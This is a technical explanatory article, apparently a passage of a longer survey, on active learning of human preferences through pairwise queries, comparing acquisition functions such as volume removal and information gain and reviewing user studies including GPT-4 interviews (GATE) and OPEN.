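# Active Learning of Human Preferences and Its Evaluation in User Studies

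## Preferences, comparisons and the learning loop

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by asking questions or offering choices. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. It notes that the right arm speed and distance from obstacles often vary from one user to another, so a single factory setting won't suit everyone. The robot could instead show its user two movements and ask which is better. Each such question is a query, and active learning means choosing each query based on earlier answers, so that the user has to answer only a few.

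In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) give two reasons to ask users for comparisons instead of having an engineer write the robot a rule or having the user take the controls and demonstrate. A written rule needs numbers, such as how many seconds of delay an extra centimetre of clearance is worth, and most people can't supply them. People also find many movements hard to demonstrate, for instance those of a robot arm with many joints.

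Even a skilled demonstration can mislead, because people don't always want a machine to do what they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive through a simulated town and expressway. In a later session, the students rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles, without knowing that one was a replay of their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and to believe that the style they preferred was their own. The sample was small and young, and nobody could get hurt in the simulator, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real roads. Still, a system that copied these drivers would have given many of them a car they liked less.

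Other kinds of feedback have their own drawbacks, which Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh list in *APReL*, their paper on a software library for this kind of learning. Pushing a moving robot arm into place can be unsafe, spoken instructions leave out detail, and rating single movements takes more mental effort than comparing them. Comparisons are easy for the user, but one choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so it matters a lot which comparisons the robot asks for.

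### Features, rewards and noisy answers

The robot needs a description of each option that it can compute with. Designers supply a short list of numbers, the option's features. For a reaching movement these might be its speed and its clearance (the distance it keeps from obstacles), each on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward function, which economists would call a utility function, then gives every option a number for how much the user values it. Most of the robotics work starts with the linear kind:

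$$R(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(x)$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th feature of option $x$, and $w_i$ is the weight this user puts on it. The designer already has the features, so learning the user's preferences means learning the weights.

This limits which preferences the model can represent. An extra centimetre of clearance counts the same whether the arm is about to touch a glass or is half a metre away from it, unless the designer makes the feature itself a nonlinear function of distance. A consideration that nobody listed as a feature, such as noise, gets no weight. Researchers accept these limits partly for computational reasons. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that the Bayesian methods described below become infeasible as the number of unknown parameters grows.

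A pairwise query shows two options, A and B, and asks which one the user prefers. If people answered perfectly, the option with the higher reward would win every time. They don't, so the learner needs a response model, an assumed link between the user's reward function and the probability of each answer. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid w) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

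The probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If there is no difference, both options are equally likely to be chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. The model therefore predicts that mistakes are most common when the options are nearly equally good. This is roughly what one would hope, but the model does not account for other sources of error, such as people changing their minds.

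The weights reflect both the user's taste and how consistently the user answers. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of all options unchanged but makes the answers more predictable, raising the 90% above to almost 99%. Some versions of the formula multiply the rewards by a separate "rationality coefficient" to represent this consistency, but nobody can tell a doubled coefficient from doubled weights by looking at choices alone. Partly for this reason, researchers often measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones by comparing only their directions, not their lengths. One such measure, weight alignment, is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which equals 1 when they point the same way.

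### One answer, worked through

Suppose the robot's user is one of two people. The hurried user puts a weight of 3.2 on speed and 1.0 on clearance. The cautious user puts 1.0 on speed and 2.4 on clearance. The robot offers a fast movement (speed 1, clearance 0) and a careful one (speed 0, clearance 1). For the hurried user, the fast movement scores 2.2 higher than the careful one, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 0.90 chance that the user answers "fast". For the cautious user, it scores 1.4 lower, and the chance is 0.20.

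What the robot knows about the weights at any moment is its belief, a probability for each candidate set of weights. Bayes' rule says how an answer changes it:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}, w)\; b_{\text{old}}(w)$$

In words, multiply each candidate's old probability by the chance that this candidate would have given the answer, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If both users are equally likely to begin with and the answer is "fast", the sums are:

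| Candidate | Belief before | Chance of "fast" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried user | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Cautious user | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.55, and 0.45 divided by 0.55 is about 0.82.

The answer "careful" would have moved the belief further. Its products are 0.05 and 0.40, so the probability of the hurried user would have dropped to 0.11. The shift is larger because the hurried user picks the careful movement 10% of the time, while the cautious user picks the fast one 20% of the time. After a first "fast", a second "fast" to the same sort of query would raise the probability from 0.82 to 0.95, while a "careful" would lower it to 0.36. No single answer makes the belief certain, because the response model always allows some chance of a slip.

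Suppose the robot had instead offered two movements, one of which was better by 0.35 in speed and 0.55 in clearance. With the weights above, that movement is ahead by 1.67 for both the hurried user and the cautious one, so each would choose it with probability 0.84. Either answer would leave the belief at 0.50, so the query would take up the user's time without teaching the robot anything.

Real systems consider a continuous range of weights, so they work with a large sample of candidate weight vectors, but the arithmetic is the same. It relies on the assumption that, given the weights, each answer depends only on the current query. Under that assumption, the order of the answers doesn't affect the final belief. The assumption fails if a user gets tired or works out what they care about halfway through.

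### The loop, and what it competes with

Active elicitation repeats this update in a loop. The algorithm scores the possible queries with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful each query would be given the current belief, and asks the one with the best score. It then uses the user's answer to update the belief. Almost all methods look only one query ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of queries is, in general, computationally intractable.

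The loop also needs a stopping rule. Many studies fix the number of queries. Bıyık and colleagues offer a more principled rule, which assigns each query a penalty, for example for the time it takes to answer, and subtracts it from the expected information gain. They prove that the robot should stop exactly when the result is negative for every available query. Somebody still has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty by trial on 100 simulated users.

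Passive elicitation has no such loop. A fixed questionnaire puts the same questions to everybody. It needs no computing between questions and makes respondents easy to compare, but it keeps asking about speed even after a user's answers have made it clear that they are in a hurry. Random queries are also passive, because earlier answers do not affect them, and they are the baseline that an active method has to beat. Demonstrations are passive in Bıyık's sense because the robot only watches and cannot ask about what it is unsure of. They combine well with active queries, though. Bıyık uses demonstrations to form the starting belief and queries to refine it, and proves that this order is the most efficient.

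In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) compared actively chosen queries with random ones. Users answered with a slider instead of a plain choice, so they could show how strongly they preferred one option. In a simulated driving task with ten features, weight alignment after 20 queries reached 0.86 when the algorithm chose queries for information gain (the expected fall in its uncertainty about the weights) and 0.75 when queries were random. Eighteen people then trained a drink-serving robot, with ten queries per method. The queries chosen for information gain led to clearly better predictions of each person's answers to further queries. People also rated the resulting movement higher, but that difference was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). So active choice helps, but random queries also work fairly well, at least when the options come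 from a sensible set.

Asking fewer queries does not necessarily reduce the user's work, because a more informative query can take longer to answer than a less informative one. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people teach household robots about their belongings, cites an earlier comparison in which active questioning improved what the robot learned without significantly reducing teaching time.

Most of these ideas predate robotics. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to turn paired comparisons into measurements on a scale. Decision analysts later interviewed people about trade-offs to build utility functions for large, one-off decisions. Market researchers developed conjoint analysis, in which respondents judge product descriptions that differ in price and other attributes, and the analyst works out how much each attribute counts. In robotics, the options are harder to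 produce. Sadigh and colleagues asked people to compare whole stretches of driving, and their system had to generate each pair while respecting the car's dynamics. It converged on the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose or generate their queries in this way.

### Three things an evaluation can ask

Once the loop has stopped, researchers can evaluate whether the learner recovered the user's weights, whether it predicts the user's choices, or whether the robot serves the user well when it acts on the model. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, group the measures in use in much the same way. Success on one of these criteria doesn't guarantee success on the others.

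Estimated weights can be checked directly only when the true weights are known, which in practice means using simulated users or goals assigned by the experimenter. Even then, an estimate can score well and still produce poor behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot that plans a curved path, trading off length against jerkiness. The user weights the two equally, at 0.5 each. Two estimates, 0.4/0.6 and 0.6/0.4, both have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. On one task, the 0.4/0.6 estimate leads to the clearly better path, judged by the user's true weights. When the goal is moved, the 0.6/0.4 estimate does better and produces exactly the user's favourite path. This happens because a wide range of weights can produce the same path, but a small change beyond that range can send the robot round the other side of an obstacle. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any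 alignment below 1, the user's worst-case loss of reward is unbounded. In their experiments on three robot tasks, the average correlation between alignment and reward was only about 0.4 to 0.45.

A robot can also perform better than one would expect from its alignment. In the driving simulation of Wilde and colleagues, one active method reached an alignment of 0.76, barely above the 0.75 from random queries. But the driving it planned collected essentially all the available reward, compared with 97% for random queries. Its acquisition function, max regret, selects pairs of options where mistaking one for the other would lose a lot of reward, so its queries focus on differences that affect the outcome.

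Prediction is easier to test with real people, because the experimenter doesn't need to know the user's true weights. The experimenter holds out some of the user's choices and checks how well the learned model predicts them. The result depends on which pairs were held out. A robot that acts on the model searches for the option with the highest predicted reward, and that option may be unlike any in the test. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows mathematically that a low enough prediction error guarantees good results even in the worst case. It also shows that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of test data on which a model can reach that level and still lead to poor behaviour.

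The remaining measure is the user's own verdict. Wilde and colleagues showed each participant the movement the robot had learned and asked how well it fitted their preferences. This comes closest to what matters, but errors in training and testing tend to coincide when both rely on human judgement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this weakness in language models, which developers train on human comparisons and often check by asking for human approval again. Similarly, a user who can't see on a video how close the robot's arm came to a glass will answer the queries wrongly and then approve of the finished behaviour for the same reason.

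## How an algorithm chooses the next question

An acquisition function has to score every possible query before the robot knows the answer. Most robotics work uses either volume removal or information gain. Volume removal gives its highest score to a question whose answer gives the robot no information, even though both methods seem to reward questions that narrow down the person's possible preferences.

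### Volume removal

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues brought volume removal to robots that learn human preferences. The method is easiest to explain for a user who never makes a mistake. Only the direction of the weights affects such a user's choices, so the robot can limit its search to weight vectors of length 1 or less, which fill a ball. Each query cuts the ball in two, and the robot discards the side that disagrees with the user's answer. The best query cuts what remains of the ball in half, because this maximizes the volume that the robot is sure to remove.

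Real users make mistakes, so an answer makes some weights less probable without ruling them out. In the Bayesian update, the products add up to less than 1 before rescaling, and the difference is the volume that the answer removes. In the example of the hurried and the cautious user, the products for "fast" added up to 0.55, so "fast" removed 0.45. The answer "careful" would have removed 0.55.

Sadigh and colleagues had the robot guard against the less useful answer. In the notation of Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the robot picks the query $Q$ that solves

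$$\max_{Q}\ \min\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A \mid Q,w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B \mid Q,w)]\,\}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the current belief. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues worked with the expected removal instead. Write $p_q$ for the robot's forecast of answer $q$, that is, the average of $P(q \mid Q,w)$ over the belief. Answer $q$ comes with probability $p_q$ and removes $1-p_q$, so the score is

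$$\sum_q p_q(1-p_q) = 1-\sum_q p_q^2$$

With two options, both versions rank all queries in the same order, and both are highest when the forecast is 50/50.

No simple formula describes a belief over continuous weights, so the robot draws a set $\Omega$ of $M$ weight vectors from it and replaces averages with sums. Maximising the expected removal then amounts to

$$\min_{Q}\ \sum_{q}\Big(\sum_{w\in\Omega} P(q \mid Q,w)\Big)^2$$

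The inner sum is $M$ times the forecast. A sum of squares is smallest when its terms are equal, so the robot looks for the query whose answer is hardest for it to predict.

### Why identical options win

An algorithm should not choose a question just because its answer is hard to predict. The answer may be unpredictable because the robot does not know what the user likes, or because the user has no basis for choosing between the options. As an example of the second case, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query maximises volume removal when all its options show the same movement.

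If there are $K$ options, the forecasts $p_q$ are $K$ numbers that add up to 1. The sum of their squares is at least $1/K$, with equality only when they are all equal, so no query can score more than $1-1/K$. If all $K$ options are the same movement, they have the same reward under any weights, and the response model gives each of them a probability of $1/K$ for every possible user. All the forecasts are then $1/K$, and the query reaches the maximum score. But the user's answer reveals nothing, because every candidate would have given it with the same probability.

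Volume removal had still worked well in practice. According to the 2019 paper, this is because the search for the best query is imperfect and often stops at a local optimum, which may be a much better question than the true maximum. But volume removal still tends to favour near-identical options. If a robot's estimate of the right reaching speed is somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half even though hardly anyone could see the difference.

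### Information gain

Information gain measures how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights:

$$I(w;q \mid Q) = H(w)-\mathbb{E}_q\,[H(w \mid q,Q)]$$

$H$ is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. With $M$ samples from the belief, the robot computes

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q}\sum_{w\in\Omega} P(q \mid Q,w)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(q \mid Q,w)}{\sum_{w'\in\Omega}P(q \mid Q,w')}$$

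This uses the same probabilities as volume removal, so it takes about the same amount of computing.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the chance that one particular user gives answer $q$, divided by the robot's forecast of $q$. The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, and splitting it gives an equivalent formula:

$$I(w;q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\,[H(q \mid w,Q)]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the user's weights were known exactly, which comes from the user's own indecision. A query scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but the user can give it easily.

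A robot may face either of two equally likely users. In query A, both users would choose at random. In query B, the first user would pick the first option with probability 0.95, and the second user would pick the second option with probability 0.95. The robot's forecast is 50/50 for both queries, so volume removal gives each a score of $1-0.25-0.25=0.5$. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit for both queries. Information gain subtracts the user's own uncertainty from this, which is 1 bit in query A and 0.29 bits in query B, so the gain is 0 for A and 0.71 bits for B. The table adds the choice between the fast and the careful movement from the previous section.

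| Query | First user picks first option | Second user picks first option | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both choose at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| B: clear but opposite tastes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.71 bits |
| Fast or careful movement | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.40 bits |

Volume removal ranks the useful question about fast and careful movements just below a pair of identical ones.

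### An "about equal" answer and a stopping rule

Users who see little difference between two options may prefer to say so. Bıyık and colleagues extended the response model with a third answer, "about equal", and a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference a user notices:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+R(B)-R(A)}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

$P(B)$ has the same form as $P(A)$, with the two rewards swapped. At $\delta=0$, the user never answers "about equal" and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. At $\delta=1$, the value used in the simulations, a user says "about equal" 46% of the time when the two options are equally good. If one option's reward is higher by 2.2, the user picks it 77% of the time, says "about equal" 19% of the time and picks the worse one 4% of the time. Without the "about equal" answer, the same user would pick the worse one 10% of the time.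 When the threshold $\delta$ differs from person to person, the robot can learn it along with the weights.

The extra answer also weakens the theorem about identical options. Three answers are hardest to predict when each has a probability of one third, and identical options no longer produce that split. At $\delta=1$ they still score 0.64 on volume removal, close to the maximum of 0.67, although their information gain remains zero.

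The previous section's stopping rule weighs each query's information gain against its cost. Its proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a query yields, on average, no more information after other queries than it would now. So if even the best query's cost exceeds its information gain now, the total cost of any further queries must exceed their total gain. In the simulations, the cost was lower for queries whose two options differed mainly in one feature, on the assumption that people find these easier to interpret. Stopping by this rule brought the total information gain, minus costs, close to the best achievable in every task.

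### What a greedy choice can guarantee

Both acquisition functions select queries greedily, meaning that they look only one query ahead. For volume removal, Sadigh and colleagues proved that if the greedy robot may ask $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many queries as the best possible strategy, it removes at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the volume that strategy would remove. With three times as many queries, it removes at least about 95% as much. The proof uses submodularity, the mathematical form of diminishing returns.

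However, the guarantee covers only the volume removed, which does not measure how much the robot learns. A robot that keeps showing identical movements removes half of the remaining volume each time without changing its belief.

Bıyık and colleagues stated the same guarantee for information gain, replacing volume with information. Yet Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, including Bıyık, write in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) that no theoretical guarantee is known for information gain. The 2019 proof treats the queries as a set chosen in advance, and information has diminishing returns for such a set. But an active learner chooses each query after receiving the previous answer, and that answer can make another question more informative than it was before. For example, asking which side of the table the user prefers becomes useful once the robot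 learns that the user wants it to work close to the table. The proof of the stopping rule has the same gap, so a robot that follows the rule may occasionally stop one question too early, when a burdensome query would have led to a valuable one.

The 2019 paper compared greedy information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues sampled 100 sets of weights to represent 100 users, and the robot chose its questions from 500,000 ready-made pairs. The learned weights aligned with the true ones faster under information gain in all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" answer. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than with random queries.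 These users answered according to the formula that the robot assumed, so the simulations did not test what happens when that formula is wrong. However, people in the accompanying user study also found the information gain questions easier, and the method became the standard baseline for later work.

### Asking in batches

Choosing a good question takes time, and the user has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh timed the one-at-a-time version of volume removal at 79 seconds per query in a driving simulator and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. When they chose queries in batches of ten, the time fell to between 4 and 6 seconds per query. Part of that gain came because the batch methods picked from ready-made pairs, while the one-at-a-time method searched the continuous space of all movements. Batching also saves time because the robot updates its belief and scores the candidates only once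 every ten questions. Several people who share the same preferences can also answer a batch in parallel.

The drawback of a batch is that the robot must choose each query without seeing the answers to the others. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries works badly, since they tend to be near-copies of each other. Checking every possible batch is impractical, as there are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose 10 queries from 200. Bıyık and Sadigh's best shortcut was successive elimination. The robot starts with the 200 most informative queries, finds the two that are most alike, drops the less informative one and repeats this until ten remain. A weaker form of the greedy guarantee still holds. The most informative query always stays in the batch, so in the worst case, where the other nine add no information, the robot needs ten times as many queries as it would if it chose them one at a time.

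Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, replaced elimination with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. In its simplest form, it gives a pair of queries a weight proportional to

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the information gains of the two queries and $s$ is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two near-copies worth 0.7 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, get a weight of 0.023. If the second query is worth only 0.5 bits but has a similarity of 0.2 to the first, the weight is 0.118, about five times as much. The robot builds its batch by adding one query at a time, always the one that raises the weight of the whole set the most. With simulated users who never made mistakes, this method learned fastest in four of five tasks. Successive elimination won the fifth,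 a lunar landing.

Ten people also tried batch selection, using the older combination of successive elimination and volume removal. Each answered 150 queries about driving and 150 about the tossing robot. Judging by eye, the researchers found the behaviour good enough after about 70 answers for driving and about 100 for tossing. Most people's driving preferences were similar, but one participant would rather hit the other car than leave the road, and another saw some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. In the tossing task, the learned weights differed according to which basket participants chose to aim for. The study shows that the method can detect real differences between people, but because it had no comparison method, it doesn't show that 70 answers is a small number for the task.

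### Rewards that are not linear

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which rules out some ordinary preferences. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that plays mini-golf and controls only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward keeps rising in some direction, so its highest point always lies at the edge of the area the robot can reach, and no choice of weights can represent a preference for a target in the middle.

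Their alternative is a Gaussian process, which has no weights to learn. The robot keeps an estimate of each option's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and assumes that options with similar features have similar rewards. An answer about two shots therefore also changes the estimates for shots with similar features.

Information gain carries over. The full formula is long, but when two options have the same estimated reward, it reduces to

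$$I \approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+2g}},\qquad c=\pi\,\sigma^2\ln 2$$

where $g$ is the variance of the difference between the two rewards, as the robot sees it, and $\sigma$ measures how noisily the user answers. Identical options have $g=0$ and score zero. If the robot is quite unsure which of two shots is better, say $g=2$ with $\sigma=1$, the question is worth about 0.41 bits.

In simulations of driving and tossing, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the linear model when the true reward was a quadratic function of the features. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster at first, but the Gaussian process caught up. The Gaussian process also did better when ten people taught a real robot the mini-golf task by comparing its shots. However, it requires a lot of computation when there are many features, so somebody still has to find a small set of good features.

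### Ignoring differences that change nothing

Information gain measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about the weights, whether or not that uncertainty affects behaviour. Quite different weights can produce the same behaviour, as the curved-path example in the previous section showed, and a question that distinguishes between them is then wasted. The max-regret method of Wilde and colleagues avoids this, but it has to compute the best movement for any set of weights, which is often slow.

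Ellis and colleagues found a way around that. The designer supplies a function $f(w,w')$ that says how alike two sets of weights are in the respects that matter, for instance whether they rank a list of movements in the same order. The robot then picks the query after which two random draws from its belief would be most alike, on average:

$$\max_Q\ \sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\,[\,P(q \mid Q,w)\,P(q \mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\,[\,P(q \mid Q,w'')\,]}$$

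All the averages are over the belief the robot already has, so it doesn't need to draw new samples for every possible answer.

Suppose there are three equally likely candidates, Ann, Ben and Cat, who never make mistakes. Ann and Ben want the same behaviour from the robot, and Cat wants something different. Let $f$ be 1 for two candidates who want the same behaviour and 0 otherwise. One query separates Cat from the other two, and another separates Ann from the other two. Both have an information gain of 0.92 bits. On the new score, the query that singles out Cat gets 1, because either answer determines how the robot should behave. The query that singles out Ann gets 0.67, because it may leave both Ben and Cat as possibilities, and they want different behaviour.

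The same formula helps when the robot learns in one place and works in another, since $f$ can compare behaviour in the place where the robot will work. Ellis and colleagues tested this on three problems. In the first, made-up movements had 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the new setting. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm then had to use what the first had learned. In the third, a standard of good writing was learned from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health and tested on a philosophy forum. The new method beat information gain on all three, by up to 85%. The users were again simulated, even in the Reddit test, where 50 random sets of weights represented different views of good writing. The designer also has to know in advance which behaviour will matter.

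### Finding only the best option

Sometimes a user only wants to find the best option, such as which flat to rent, and doesn't care whether the system learns how they would rank the bad ones. With 15 options there are 105 possible pairs, and comparing two clearly bad options is of little use. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) presents ALEC, a method designed for this case. ALEC is in the tradition of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision aid in which users say how many times better one option is than another, which gives more information than a plain choice.

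ALEC starts with a few comparisons that link all the options, enough to estimate a score for each. It then ranks the options and asks the user to compare the top one with the highest-ranked option it hasn't yet been compared with. ALEC ranks the options again after each answer, and if a different option comes out on top, the next questions are about that option. In an example with seven drinks, the user first made six comparisons. ALEC settled on water after two more, having asked about 8 of the 21 possible pairs.

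The stopping rule also fits the narrower aim. For each option other than the current leader, the system computes the probability that it is better than the leader by more than a margin the user can tolerate, say 5%. It stops asking questions when these probabilities add up to 10% or less. Two options that are nearly tied at the top therefore don't prolong the questioning, because either is acceptable.

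In simulations with 15 options and moderately noisy answers, ALEC found the best option in 68% of runs after 30 comparisons. A design meant to estimate all the scores accurately found it in 61%, no better than random questions. An improved version of a rule from 1987 reached 71%, so ALEC isn't clearly the best of its kind. After 45 comparisons, ALEC found the best option in 75% of runs, against 76% when the simulated user answered all 105 possible comparisons. The stopping rule saved between 11% and 36% of the questions that followed the opening ones. When it stopped early, the loss exceeded the 5% margin in at most 9.5% of runs. That figure depends on a cautious guess about how noisy the user's answers are, and it rose to over 17% with a more optimistic guess and very noisy answers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek have not yet tested the method on people.

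### Telling the robot what its teacher missed

Any acquisition function chooses questions based on the robot's current belief, so it can choose poorly if that belief is wrong. The starting belief often comes from demonstrations, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), but people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop and pay no attention to how close the arm comes to a person. The robot may then conclude that the distance to people hardly matters.

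Choosing questions by information gain is a slow way to correct a confident but mistaken belief, because information gain depends on how uncertain the robot is, not on whether the robot is wrong. Suppose the demonstrations leave the robot mistakenly 95% sure that distance to people is unimportant. A question that would settle the matter is then worth only 0.29 bits, compared with a full bit if the robot had started at 50/50, so the robot will ask other questions first.

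Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, change the starting belief accordingly. Their method sorts features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It detects poorly taught features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and irrelevant ones by asking a language model, GPT-5.2, ten times about each feature. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features. It resets its belief about the poorly taught ones, so that all values of their weights are equally plausible, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. No other change is needed, because the uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features and information gain therefore selects pairs of movements that differ in them.

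They tested this on a simulated robot arm that carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations and neglected one or two of the four features that mattered. The standard method, used for comparison, also chose queries by information gain but started from the uncorrected belief. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, starting from the corrected belief led to movements with an average of 13.0% more reward than the standard method after 5 queries and 11.3% more after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 queries, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about the neglected ones.

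Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell the user which feature to focus on. In a user study, both the corrected belief and this explanation improved what the robot learned. In simulations where the teacher had neglected a single feature, the explanation helped only for the first few queries. Performance then declined because users who looked only at that feature, the distance to the person, no longer showed the robot how to balance it against the others. The method also depends on correctly identifying which features were neglected. If it marks a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot discards what it had learned correctly and performs worse until it relearns this from the user's answers.

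## Questions asked in ordinary language by a language model

All the methods so far start from a list of features that a designer wrote. For a robot arm, four or five numbers may be enough. Listing what makes somebody want to read a news article is much harder, and even with a list, somebody has to work out how much science or celebrity gossip each article contains. These methods also can't use preferences that people state in their own words. If a user likes tennis articles only when they include tips for improving the user's own serve, a model with a single "tennis" feature can't represent the condition about tips.

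A language model can help by proposing features, wording questions and interpreting free-form answers. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) used language models to interpret such answers. Participants looked at images and described how fast a robot should drive in the places shown and how much distance it should keep from people and obstacles. The models turned these descriptions into rules and then into numerical preferences, and participants mostly rated the results well. No robot drove with these preferences during the study, so the ratings show that participants agreed with the models' account of their wishes, but not whether they would have liked the driving.

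A language model that only chats with the user keeps no explicit belief about them and has no formula for how useful a question would be. It could still ask good questions, because it has learned a lot about what people tend to care about.

### GATE: an interview by GPT-4

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave GPT-4 a description of the topic and the conversation so far, and told it to write the most informative next question. GPT-4, rather than an acquisition function, judged how informative a question would be.

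The study tried three styles of question. In the first, GPT-4 made up test cases for the user to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine. In the second, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health. In the third, it asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the user has and why. Users could answer all three in free text.

The study covered three domains: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. People disagreed enough in these domains for elicitation to be worthwhile. The entropy of the split between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 0.77 bits per test question, out of a possible 1.

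Li and colleagues recruited 388 people, about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and domain. Each person spent up to five minutes on the elicitation and then answered a set of held-out test questions. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would answer "yes" to each question. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person answered "yes" and 0.2 if they answered "no". The researchers measured the improvement over GPT-4's score without a transcript, both at the end and over the whole five minutes, so that learning early raised a method's score.

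In all three domains, the study mainly compared GATE with a prompt in which users described their preferences in their own words. For articles, it added two other methods. Some participants judged random articles from a collection of 160,000, and others judged articles that an algorithm took in turn from 15 clusters of similar stories. Li and colleagues call the cluster method active learning, but it selected articles only for variety, and a user's answers didn't affect which cluster came next. The study therefore didn't test GATE against queries chosen for information gain.

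GATE did better than user-written prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons at the end of the interview, and in 7 of 10 when learning early in the interview also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in every domain. However, Li and colleagues found significant advantages over the other methods only for articles and email addresses. The bread study had too few participants to show whether GATE was better there. For articles, GATE also did significantly better than both methods that asked users to judge ready-made articles, and open-ended questions did particularly well.

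On a 1-to-7 scale of mental demand, participants generally rated the interviews no harder than writing a prompt, and often easier, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. Prompt writers also overestimated how much they had covered. After seeing the test questions, they lowered their coverage ratings from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the bread question. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email domain, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with people's written prompts than with no information, although the difference could be due to chance.

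An interview might change people's preferences instead of just revealing them. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said "yes" to each test question after a GATE interview with the share among people who had written a prompt instead. The shares were similar, which rules out a large shift in one direction, but shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out. The prompt writers had also just spent several minutes thinking about their preferences, so their answers don't show what people would have said without any elicitation.

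GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, which makes the results harder to interpret. A style of question could score well either because it drew out more information or because GPT-4 was better at using that kind of answer.

### OPEN: a language model with a Bayesian model behind it

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, separated these two explanations. Their system, OPEN, uses GPT-4 for the language and the Bayesian methods of the previous sections for the reasoning about preferences. It works in six steps:

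1. GPT-4 reads a description of the domain and proposes ten features, such as whether an article discusses science.
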